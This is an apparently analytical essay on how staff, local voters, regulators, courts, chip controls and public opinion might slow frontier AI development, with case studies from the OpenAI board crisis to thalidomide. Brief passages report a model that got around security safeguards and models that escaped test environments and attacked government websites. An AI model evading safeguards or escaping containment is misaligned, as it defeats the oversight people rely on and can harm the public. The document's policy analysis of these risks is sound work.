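Staff pressure quickly reversed a board decision at OpenAI in November 2023. A nonprofit board, whose duty was to humanity and not to investors, then controlled the company. On 17 November it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, had offered jobs to all of them. Altman returned as chief executive five days after his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

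The staff's threat to leave was believable because they had somewhere to go together. The board could have replaced fifty engineers, but not nine-tenths of the company. If that many had left, the board would have kept its legal authority over an organisation with almost no staff.

This episode is less encouraging for people who hope that employees will restrain AI companies. The staff used their power against the one body that had a formal duty to put OpenAI's mission above profit. They also had money at stake, since many were about to sell shares in a sale that valued the company at $86 billion. Employees who demanded that a company halt a product would have to be willing to give up that kind of money. But the board had not accused Altman of releasing an unsafe model, so the episode doesn't show that staff would have overruled a decision about safety.

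### What AI staff asked for in 2026

On 28 July 2026, Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* on a letter from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The letter now has 1,171 signatories. In it, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They don't ask anyone to stop development or threaten to act if their request is ignored.

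The letter is also unusual for a staff letter because company leaders signed it, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Some of them could slow down their own company's research the next day, but according to the letter, each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The letter is therefore better understood as a joint appeal to government than as pressure on employers.

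Both leading companies slowed some of their work in the following months, but it is hard to credit the letter with this. OpenAI delayed training in September because one of its models had got around security safeguards. Amodei presented Anthropic's November delay as a precaution (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*) and did not attribute it to staff pressure. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a more modest reason for signing, that the letter helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. People are more willing to take a risk at work when they know that colleagues agree with them.

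Mills found in November that some people inside Anthropic and OpenAI thought the companies should stop training new models entirely, and that several employees believed executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. But Lotz describes a different view among some Anthropic employees, that humanity will safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Amodei has rejected that idea and disputed the reporting.

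Employees who wanted to stop a training run could withhold several things, and the company could replace some much more easily than others.

- **Ordinary labour.** A company can usually hire another good engineer within months, especially at the salaries AI companies pay.
- **Rare skill.** Few people know how to run a very large training run. If most of them refused together, the company might lose months.
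- **Silence.** An employee who tells a regulator or reporter about a hidden danger can't be replaced by someone more discreet once the news is out.
- **Willingness to join.** Companies compete for recruits, which is why Amodei asks new staff to tell rivals which safety practices attracted them.

Mowshowitz likes that last practice but sees a weakness in it. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name a safety practice because they think the company wants to hear it, which would give rivals a false impression of what recruits care about. A rival that discovered this would have less reason to copy that safety practice.

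When employees resign individually over safety, the most worried tend to leave first, so those who remain are on average less worried and less likely to join the next protest. Employees who leave for a rival still help speed up the field. Those who stay and refuse a particular task as a group avoid both problems, though they risk dismissal.

The staff's leverage will probably shrink. According to the letter, leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Once models can do most of a researcher's work, a company will lose much less when its researchers refuse to do it. Employees who might want to use their leverage later therefore have a reason to agree now on what would make them use it.

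### Data centres and local votes

AI companies need sites for their data centres, and local people can refuse them planning permission, water or tax breaks, either through their council or by voting on the question directly. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, by CNBC's count. Voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them, and its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

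Opponents mostly cite electricity bills, water use and air pollution, so these votes were rarely attempts to stop AI. The votes could still slow AI down if companies ended up with less computing capacity than they would otherwise have had.

Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition to data centres, estimated that such opposition had blocked $18 billion worth of American projects by March 2025 and delayed another $46 billion. The news site Heatmap counted at least 25 projects that developers cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024. Together they would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts of electricity, about half of what OpenAI and its partners were planning for their Stargate data centres alone. The effect of the November votes is harder to measure in gigawatts, because a rule about future construction also discourages projects that nobody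 has proposed yet.

These counts also overstate how much capacity the industry lost, because a project that moves to the next county still counts as blocked in the first one. In August 2025, for example, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre called Project Blue after residents objected to the water it would use. The developer continued with the project outside the city limits and changed the design to use air cooling. Microsoft gave up a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, that autumn and said it would look for another one nearby.

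Nobody has a good estimate of how much of the cancelled capacity companies later built elsewhere. The share probably depends on how many other suitable sites there are. Suppose a company needs ten sites and has found fifteen. If towns reject four, it can still build all ten, though perhaps later or at greater cost. If they reject eight, it is three sites short. The first refusals may therefore barely affect total capacity, while later ones reduce it substantially. Sites with enough electricity are scarce and a new grid connection can take years, so refusals may start to limit what companies can build in the United States even while plenty of empty land remains. Companies could also build more abroad, as OpenAI and its partners are doing in the United Arab Emirates.

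Opposition has already changed what companies offer. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay enough for electricity that its data centres wouldn't raise residents' bills, and to stop asking for local property tax breaks. These promises may remove the objections of many voters, who could then approve the next project. The campaigns could therefore win better terms for residents without slowing AI, which might disappoint anyone who supported them for that purpose.

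A company that can't move its project is much more vulnerable to local opposition. The Long Island Lighting Company built a nuclear power station at Shoreham, New York, in the 1970s and early 1980s. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, federal rules required a plan for evacuating the area around a plant. Suffolk County decided in 1983 that no safe evacuation was possible, and the governor, Mario Cuomo, refused to approve the company's own plan. The finished plant never operated commercially, and customers paid most of its cost of about $6 billion. The protesters won because the company needed local and state officials to cooperate on an evacuation plan and couldn't get that cooperation anywhere else.

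### How far each group gets, and who helps

| Group | What it withholds | Strongest result | Ally who mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protesters in Germany | Reputation, quick permits | Plants delayed or moved abroad | Green politicians, some judges, rival executives |
| Consumers of NewLeaf potatoes | Expected purchases | Halt | McDonald's and other large buyers |
| Google staff | Labour, reputation | Halt at Google, while others continued | None with formal power |
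| OpenAI staff | Almost all the labour | Board decision reversed in five days | Microsoft |
| AI staff in 2026 | Nothing so far | A request to government | Executives who signed |
| Opponents of data centres | Sites | Some projects cancelled, others moved or redesigned | Local councils |
| Opponents of Shoreham | An evacuation plan | Halt | County and state governments |

Employees seem best placed to delay or steer an AI company, because they know what it is doing before anyone else and can act before release. Consumers have more influence over what a company sells them than over whether it builds a model. Protesters depend most on how other people react. Local voters can block a particular data centre and perhaps delay the industry, but they have no say over what a company trains in the data centres it already has.

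The 2026 letter has not yet produced a clear result. Of the other six efforts in the table, five relied on an ally with formal authority or a great deal of money. The exception was Google's staff, whose request required little sacrifice from the company. These are well-known cases, not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often allies are necessary. But corporate campaigns of the 1990s and early 2000s followed a similar pattern. Widespread protest helped activists most when the target company was highly visible and either the state supported the activists or the media examined the company closely.

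What each group could achieve also depended on the kind of ally it had. McDonald's could end the market for a type of potato because it bought so many potatoes, and Microsoft could make the threat of a mass resignation credible because it could hire everyone. Neither could have stopped a rival company that didn't need its business. The 1,171 AI employees want something that would apply to every developer, including those whose staff didn't sign, which is presumably why they addressed their letter to a government.

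## What governments and courts can compel

A government can force a company to stop deploying a technology, but only if it has the legal power to do so. Most such powers require someone to prove something first, and whoever has the burden of proof loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Evidence about a new technology usually is inconclusive, so the rule about who must prove what often decides the outcome.

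### How Frances Kelsey held back thalidomide

In 1937 an American company sold a medicine made with a poisonous solvent, and it killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before selling it. But if the agency did not object within 60 days, the manufacturer could sell the drug.

In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that West Germans had been buying without a prescription since 1957. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had started work there a month earlier. She thought the evidence of safety was poor and told Merrell that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period. She did this repeatedly for more than a year. In February 1961 she read in a British medical journal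 that some long-term users had nerve damage, and she asked Merrell for evidence about that and about safety in pregnancy. Merrell's staff contacted the agency about 50 times to hurry her.

In November 1961 a German doctor linked thalidomide to severely shortened limbs in newborns. The German manufacturer withdrew the drug within days, and the following March Merrell gave up its application to sell it in the United States. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, including 17 in the United States by the FDA's count.

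To hold up thalidomide in 1960, Kelsey only had to find that Merrell had not shown it was safe. She didn't have to prove that it caused birth defects, which she couldn't have done then. This standard avoids part of Collingridge's dilemma because a regulator can act before knowing what the harm will be. But the delay helped only because patients in other countries were already taking the drug. Companies often launch an AI model in many countries on the same day, so a regulator would have much less chance to learn from harm in other countries.

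The 1938 law also did little to control experiments. Merrell gave more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 doctors to try on their patients, which is how some of the American children were harmed. A law that covers only the public release of AI models leaves a similar gap for their internal use.

Congress closed the gap in October 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, but his bill was stalled until newspapers reported Kelsey's story that summer. The new law ended the automatic approval of drugs when the FDA did not act in time, required proof that a drug was effective as well as safe, and gave the FDA power over trials. But the economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching the market each year. Other economists dispute how much of the fall it caused.

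### Other ways to stop a product

| Instrument | How it works | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | Nobody may sell the product until an agency agrees | The company, that the product is safe enough |
| Ban | Selling or using the product is illegal | A legislature needs only votes, but an agency usually has to justify a ban with evidence |
| Injunction | A court orders the company to stop | Whoever asks for the order, that the company is probably breaking the law and that paying money later wouldn't repair the harm |
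| Liability | The company pays for harm afterwards | The injured person, that the product caused the harm and usually that it was defective or the company careless |
| Control of an input | A supplier needs a licence to sell something the company can't do without | The supplier or buyer, that the sale meets the conditions |

An agency can fail to ban even a product known to be deadly. The EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on nearly all asbestos products and issued it in 1989. Two years later a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban because the agency hadn't shown that milder measures would be inadequate. The EPA did not ban the last type of asbestos still in use until 2024.

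Injunctions are often easiest to win when somebody has skipped a required legal procedure. In 1984 the campaigner Jeremy Rifkin persuaded a federal judge to stop University of California scientists from spraying potato plants with bacteria genetically engineered to prevent frost damage. Rifkin showed that the government had approved the experiment without a proper environmental review, and he didn't have to show that the bacteria were dangerous. The scientists did the review and ran their test in 1987, so the injunction delayed them by about three years. The same tactic is harder to use against American AI companies because federal law requires them to follow few procedures.

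Liability can deter companies before any harm happens, if they fear it enough. In the 1950s, American firms were reluctant to build nuclear power stations until Congress limited their liability for accidents in 1957. But a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose an AI model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but a company worth $500 billion could lose at most that amount, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion. If it expected to earn $6 billion from the model, it would still profit from releasing it. Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap for large accidents, but neither liability nor insurance helps with extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

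### The AI laws that exist

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have gone to court to stop them, but would have had to prove the risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that it would give the public a false sense of security by regulating only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

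A year later he signed SB 53, which requires much less. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law also protects employees who reveal dangers. It doesn't let the state block a model, and the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is trivial for a company that earns billions. But unlike voluntary accords, it makes breaking a published safety promise illegal. New York has passed a similar law.

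The European Union's AI Act has banned a few uses of AI since February 2025, such as some kinds of social scoring. Companies that sell AI for high-risk purposes like hiring must document that it meets the rules before they sell it, though most can do the assessment themselves. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the act presumes to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must test for serious risks and reduce them. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, or make them restrict or withdraw a model. Developers don't need approval before releasing a model, so the Commission has to justify any such action.

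The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and member states agreed on December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The main high-risk rules will therefore arrive more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the act in April 2021. ChatGPT was released during that period. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's slow, tree-like creature.

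China already has something close to approval before release. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public have had to pass a security assessment, largely to control political content. Models used only within a company are exempt. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. The agency left the details open, but if the standards cover training as well as public services, China could regulate AI earlier in its development than California does.

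### Congress and the states

The United States had no federal law on the safety of frontier models in early December 2026. Congress had several drafts to choose from that year, and most of the argument was about preemption, which means replacing state laws with a federal one.

- In June two members of the House, a Republican and a Democrat, proposed suspending state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.
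- In July some of the same people introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size, and would set uniform national standards.
- In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let Washington block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported.

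A federal law that replaced SB 53 with something weaker would leave companies freer than they are now. Preemption makes more sense in a law like the September draft, which includes a power to block models, because that power matters more than anything in SB 53.

None of these had passed by December. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that Congress could plausibly pass at most a weak measure on AI's electricity costs before the midterm elections. The administration wasn't pressing Congress to do more. That month David Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fears about AI were "becoming a panic".

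Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) think this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but they don't expect it to end the patchwork of state laws. President Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. He signed an order in 2025 to curtail state AI laws, but only Congress or a court can invalidate one, and both Republican and Democratic states have kept passing them.

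### Amodei's five principles

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei proposed and explained five principles for a law on frontier AI. The technology investor Michael Parekh summarised them in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026).

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess a frontier model's risks each time it started training one or using one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
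2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or private testers they license, would check models for dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of human control. The government could block a release or a training run, following a defined procedure so that its decisions would not be arbitrary or secret.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Companies would have to admit outside evaluators of the kind Anthropic already hosts.
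4. **Speed limits.** A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next.
5. **Pacing.** A qualified agency would hold back models that reach a threshold of capability without safeguards to match.

Amodei wants the law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Parekh thinks the second and fifth principles together are close to a licence to train.

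The speed limit is the newest idea, and it would slow a company more as AI took over more of the research. If a company took 180 days to build each model and made no progress while it waited, a 60-day wait would lengthen the cycle by a third. If AI had cut the building time to 30 days, the same wait would triple the cycle, and Anthropic's 14-day wait would lengthen it by about half. The real effect would be smaller because people and older models would keep working during the wait. According to The Straits Times, Amodei says AI can't yet build its successors without human help but could in the near future, so the limit is mostly a precaution.

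The speed limit would also be hard to enforce. A researcher who asks a new model to fix some code may be breaking the rule, and nobody outside the company would see it. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on the embedded evaluators.

In September, Amodei suggested that a government could control the pace of AI by capping the compute used for research into new capabilities. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, whereas a cap only slows everyone down. When tests of a model are inconclusive, much depends on who has the burden of proof. An agency can hold the model back, as Kelsey did with thalidomide, if the company has to show that its safeguards are good enough. An agency that has to prove the safeguards inadequate may fail, as the EPA did with asbestos, and it would have to keep updating its evidence because the product changes every few months.

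### Whether the rules would favour large companies

Sacks objects that small companies couldn't afford to follow such rules. In a post that VandeHei and Allen quote, he calls them "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and says they don't work at all for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting. In October he had complained about a bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model, and he warned that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

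Sacks has a point about the threshold. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, roughly the figures for Nvidia's H100 in 2025. Then

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 7 million hours, or about $14 million

Many start-ups can raise that much, and computing gets cheaper every year. The threshold in California's SB 53, 10²⁶ operations, costs ten times as much to reach. SB 53 also reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the FRONTIER Act likewise varies its requirements with size. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, told Ripon Advance that it focuses on only a handful of companies.

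Exempting small companies answers most of the worry about cost. But AI safety advocates also reply, according to VandeHei and Allen, that small models can be dangerous, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. The exemption will miss some of those. Testing for dangerous capabilities would catch more of them, but somebody would have to pay for testing models that turn out to be harmless.

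Businesses that customise an existing model are easier to protect. European guidelines generally treat a company as the developer of a modified model only if its changes used more than a third of the computing that went into the original, and few businesses use close to that much.

Anthropic would probably gain if costly rules kept start-ups out, so Sacks has reason to be suspicious of its drafting. But its main rivals, OpenAI and Google, can afford lawyers just as easily. A power to block training runs would also hurt the leading company most, and in late 2026 that was arguably Anthropic.

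### Suits to halt AI development

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop the development of advanced AI, which Congress had not done. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026).

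California forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits argue that the companies' practices create a public nuisance, which is a harm to the whole community's health and enjoyment. They cite models that escaped their test environments and attacked government websites, as well as warnings from Amodei and Elon Musk that AI could destroy civilisation. They want a court to bar the companies from further developing their most advanced models. The case had hardly begun by early December.

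The nonprofits first have to show that they have the right to sue. Since 2004, this law has let private plaintiffs sue only if they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. California's highest court made this requirement easier for organisations to meet in 2023, when it ruled that staff time diverted to fighting the practice can count as such a loss.

Proving the nuisance looks harder. California courts have applied nuisance law to manufacturers before, and in 2019 three former makers of lead paint agreed to pay $305 million towards removing it from homes. But lead paint had already poisoned children for decades, while the nonprofits are mainly asking a judge to prevent harm that hasn't happened. The executives' warnings show that the companies knew of the danger, but don't show how likely it is. A judge might also prefer to let a legislature decide which models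 count as too advanced. An order about security or testing seems more likely than a halt.

The suit could matter even if it fails. If it gets far enough, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question executives under oath. Until now, outsiders have depended on what people inside the companies choose to tell them.

State governments don't face the same problem of showing a loss. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June for allegedly misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and harming children. In September he asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and that motion was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They are seeking fines and an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure that the models are aligned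 with human values.

The remedies do not match those complaints. Courts usually fit an injunction to the wrong proved in the case, and a chatbot that gives a teenager terrible advice is a different problem from a model that improves itself. OpenAI objects that rules should apply to the whole industry. A court can bind only the companies before it, so even a complete victory over OpenAI would leave other companies free to continue.

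### The request to pause cryptography research

Governments sometimes make requests of companies because they have no clear power to give orders. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect privacy for decades. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, VandeHei and Allen reported, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group.

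A few days later, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies' joint statement on 5 December did not announce a pause. It said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. They had already told the government about the weaknesses, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public.

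The NSA got some of the secrecy it wanted, but not the pause in research. It might have got more by threatening to withhold contracts, though an order to stop would have been difficult to defend in court. In 1979 the US government did win an injunction against a magazine, *The Progressive*, that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed much the same information. Commenting on the NSA's request, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser said she favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.

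### Chips as a point of control

Governments can control chips more easily than ideas. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, according to *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A regulator can find a cluster of that size and refuse to let it run, much as export officials can refuse a licence to ship chips abroad. The regulator doesn't have to prove that a particular model would be dangerous.

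The trained model, however, can run on a handful of chips. The paper therefore argues for preventing dangerous models from being trained, because it may be too late to stop them afterwards. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive, and nobody can prove to a rival government that every copy has been deleted.

Control over training weakens as algorithms improve. Carlsmith points out that whatever compute escapes a restriction becomes more potent over time, at least for someone with access to the best algorithms. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The range is enormous. For a model that takes 100,000 chips today, the time until someone could train its equal on 100 chips in the same number of days would be

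log(1,000) ÷ log(3) ≈ 6.3 years, or log(1,000) ÷ log(60) ≈ 1.7 years

At the slower rate, a government would have time to pass a law, write the rules and revise them, but at the faster one it might still be holding hearings when the chips it was tracking no longer mattered. Governments could also restrict research to slow this down, but that would achieve little once AI could do the research itself.

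The paper lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. It rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including algorithmic progress and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. It rates the spread of chips to places where nobody can track them as difficult to reverse, but the political influence of AI companies and a state's refusal to accept inspectors as reversible. This is a reason to address the spread of chips early, even while the politics looks hopeless.

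Some of the institute's recommendations would cost little now and fit Carlsmith's idea of building the brakes. Governments could require new chips to report their location and encourage small buyers to rent computing power from large data centres. The institute wants governments to restrain AI, so it has reason to stress urgency. It admits that nobody knows where the point of no return lies.

### Lobbying and election money

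AI companies can also use the political system, and they have a lot to protect. Karpf notes that Anthropic boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion before its share sale. OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, nearly seven times as much as the year before.

Elections attract far larger sums. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a campaign fund with more than $100 million. The fund supports a single national framework in place of state rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the state's frontier AI law. Fifteen months later Brockman co-wrote OpenAI's call for limits on superintelligence. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI regulation.

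*The Closing Window* expects the companies to grow more powerful and to lobby against restraint. Their leaders tend to believe in the benefits of advanced AI and stand to gain enormously from building it. The companies may also use AI to persuade the public, and the paper mentions one that apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit its critics.

It is uncertain how much the industry's political efforts affect policy. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Newsom vetoed it, but he might have done so anyway. Parts of the industry wanted a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 against it in July 2025. According to Parekh, candidates for governor who promised tougher rules for data centres won in several states in November 2026.

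Money probably has less influence on issues that voters follow closely than on the wording of bills, which few voters read. A lobbyist who can't defeat an AI law may still persuade legislators to define deployment as public release only. Companies could then keep using their strongest models internally without telling anyone.

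## How beliefs about human control affect what people do

A company has less need to lobby against a law if voters and legislators already believe no law could work. Someone who thinks AI is unstoppable has little reason to sign a petition, refuse a task at work or vote on the issue. It is fairly easy to find out how many people think this way, but much harder to show that the belief changes what they do.

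### What people want and what they expect

In autumn 2025, 64% of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers could prove it safe, but about half expected companies to develop it quickly with minimal safeguards. These figures come from a survey of 2,000 people, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

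The institute campaigns for a pause, so the way its pollster asked the question matters. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette's full results, shows that respondents rated several approaches one by one and could support them all. Regulating AI like ordinary software was at least as popular as a pause, which 64% supported. At least 28% must therefore have supported both (64 + 64 − 100), although software-style rules would let development continue. So 64% is the share who would accept a pause, and fewer people may prefer it to the other approaches.

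People who expect more capable AI haven't necessarily given up on controlling it. In one poll, three-quarters of respondents expected someone to build expert-level AI, which can do a wide range of tasks as well as skilled professionals, and only 15% thought something would prevent it. The pollsters also tested what respondents knew about current AI. Among those with the highest scores, 86% expected expert-level AI, compared with 59% of those with the lowest, and the high scorers were also the most likely to want strong regulation.

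In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 57% of Americans said they had not much control, or none, over whether AI is used in their lives. Another 30% said they had some, and 13% said they had quite a bit or more. About six in ten wanted more control, while 17% were comfortable with what they had. Personal control is different from society's ability to stop a company. A job applicant can't prevent an employer from screening applications with AI, but might still think Congress could.

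Polls in 2026 found that most Americans think AI is moving too fast, though the exact wording of the questions varied. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) put the share at 63% in February. A YouGov (2026) poll put it at 71% in May, and an AP-NORC poll put it at 64% in late September, as reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026).

Most people have little confidence in the institutions that could slow AI down. In the February survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024, and about six in ten lacked confidence in the companies. In September, 39% said they could trust neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than trusted either party over the other.

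### Perceived efficacy

Perceived efficacy is a person's belief that an action, their own or their group's, would change the outcome. It seems to matter most when people are frightened. The communication researcher Kim Witte published an influential account of this in 1992. Simplified, it goes like this:

1. A person hears about a threat and judges how serious it is and whether it could affect them. If it seems minor, they ignore it.
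2. If it seems serious, they ask whether anything would reduce the danger and whether they could do it.
3. If they think so, they try to reduce the danger.
4. If they don't, they try to reduce their fear instead. They may avoid the subject, deny the danger or decide that whoever warned them is exaggerating.

A small experiment from 1965 shows that giving people a practical next step can make them much more likely to act. Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave Yale students leaflets about tetanus, some of them frightening. The frightening leaflets made students more willing to get vaccinated, but hardly any went unless they also received a map to the health centre and suggestions for fitting in a visit. About 28% of the students with those instructions got the injection, compared with 3% of those without.

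Later evidence is less clear about the fourth step. In 2013 Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok found only six experiments that had varied both threat and efficacy and then measured behaviour. Together, these showed that a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. Two years later Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 papers, many of which measured attitudes or intentions. Frightening messages worked about twice as well when they included something people could do, but they still had some effect without it. It therefore seems safe to say that fear works better with efficacy, but much less certain that fear without efficacy usually makes people turn away.

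Most research on how beliefs about control affect behavior is about health, where one person can get vaccinated or stop smoking alone. Nobody can slow AI alone, so people's beliefs about what a group can achieve are probably more important. In 2008, Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears combined studies of protest and similar action and found a correlation of about 0.34 between believing that a group could succeed and taking part or being willing to. The belief therefore accounts statistically for about 12% of the differences between people in participation or willingness. Its real influence could be smaller, because people may come to believe in protest after joining a successful one.

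*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found in American survey data from 2023 that people who trusted the government more were also more likely to support slowing AI down or banning advanced forms of it. Perhaps people favour rules when they expect someone to enforce them, or perhaps people who trust the government like regulation more in general.

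### Accepting what looks certain

People who can't change an outcome may also decide that it isn't so bad. Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost tested this before the 2000 American presidential election by surveying 288 people and giving different groups different forecasts of whether George W. Bush or Al Gore would win. Democrats and Republicans both rated each candidate's presidency as more desirable when the forecast made it look more likely, but people without a party preference didn't. In a second experiment, students judged a large increase in tuition fees less harshly when they thought it was more likely.

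These experiments randomly varied what people believed, so they show that expecting an outcome can change how much people like it. But they measured opinions and didn't test whether anyone became less willing to campaign.

Small doubts about whether a change will happen can reverse the effect. In a 2012 experiment, Kristin Laurin, Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons told some participants that a lower speed limit would definitely come into force, and others that there was still a small chance it wouldn't. Compared with people who were told neither, the first group viewed the change more favourably and the second group less favourably. Psychologists call the second response reactance, meaning resisting a threat to one's freedom. On this evidence, telling people that AI is probably coming could provoke opposition, while telling them it is certainly coming might encourage acceptance.

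In 2018, Laurin published a study of three real changes: a ban on selling plastic water bottles on city property in San Francisco, a ban on smoking in certain public places in Ontario, and Donald Trump's first inauguration. In each case, people viewed the change more favourably in the days just after it took effect than just before. Ontario smokers also remembered having smoked less in the places where the ban now applied. These events were not randomly assigned, so something else could have changed that week, but the same thing is unlikely to have happened all three times.

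Two of those three changes were restrictions. If people come to accept whatever looks settled, they could come to accept a firm law against some use of AI as much as the technology itself. Polls suggest that people haven't come to accept AI. Most Americans expect advanced AI, but most also think it is moving too fast, and the share with little confidence in the government to regulate it has grown. One possible reason is that few of them regard every detail of what is coming as certain.

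### Messages about AI

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes a late 2024 experiment that tested whether political messages about AI make people more willing to act. It involved 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by an invented politician about AI, automation and jobs, while a control group read nothing. The participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three petitions.

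| Statement | Wanting politicians to intervene (64% in the control group) | Willing to sign a petition (45% in the control group) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement convinced more people that someone should act, but didn't make them noticeably more willing to act themselves. With groups of about 3,000 people, the experiment could have missed an effect of one or two points. The paper's subtitle, that politicising AI "reduces mobilization potential", is too broad, because only two of the three statements reduced it.

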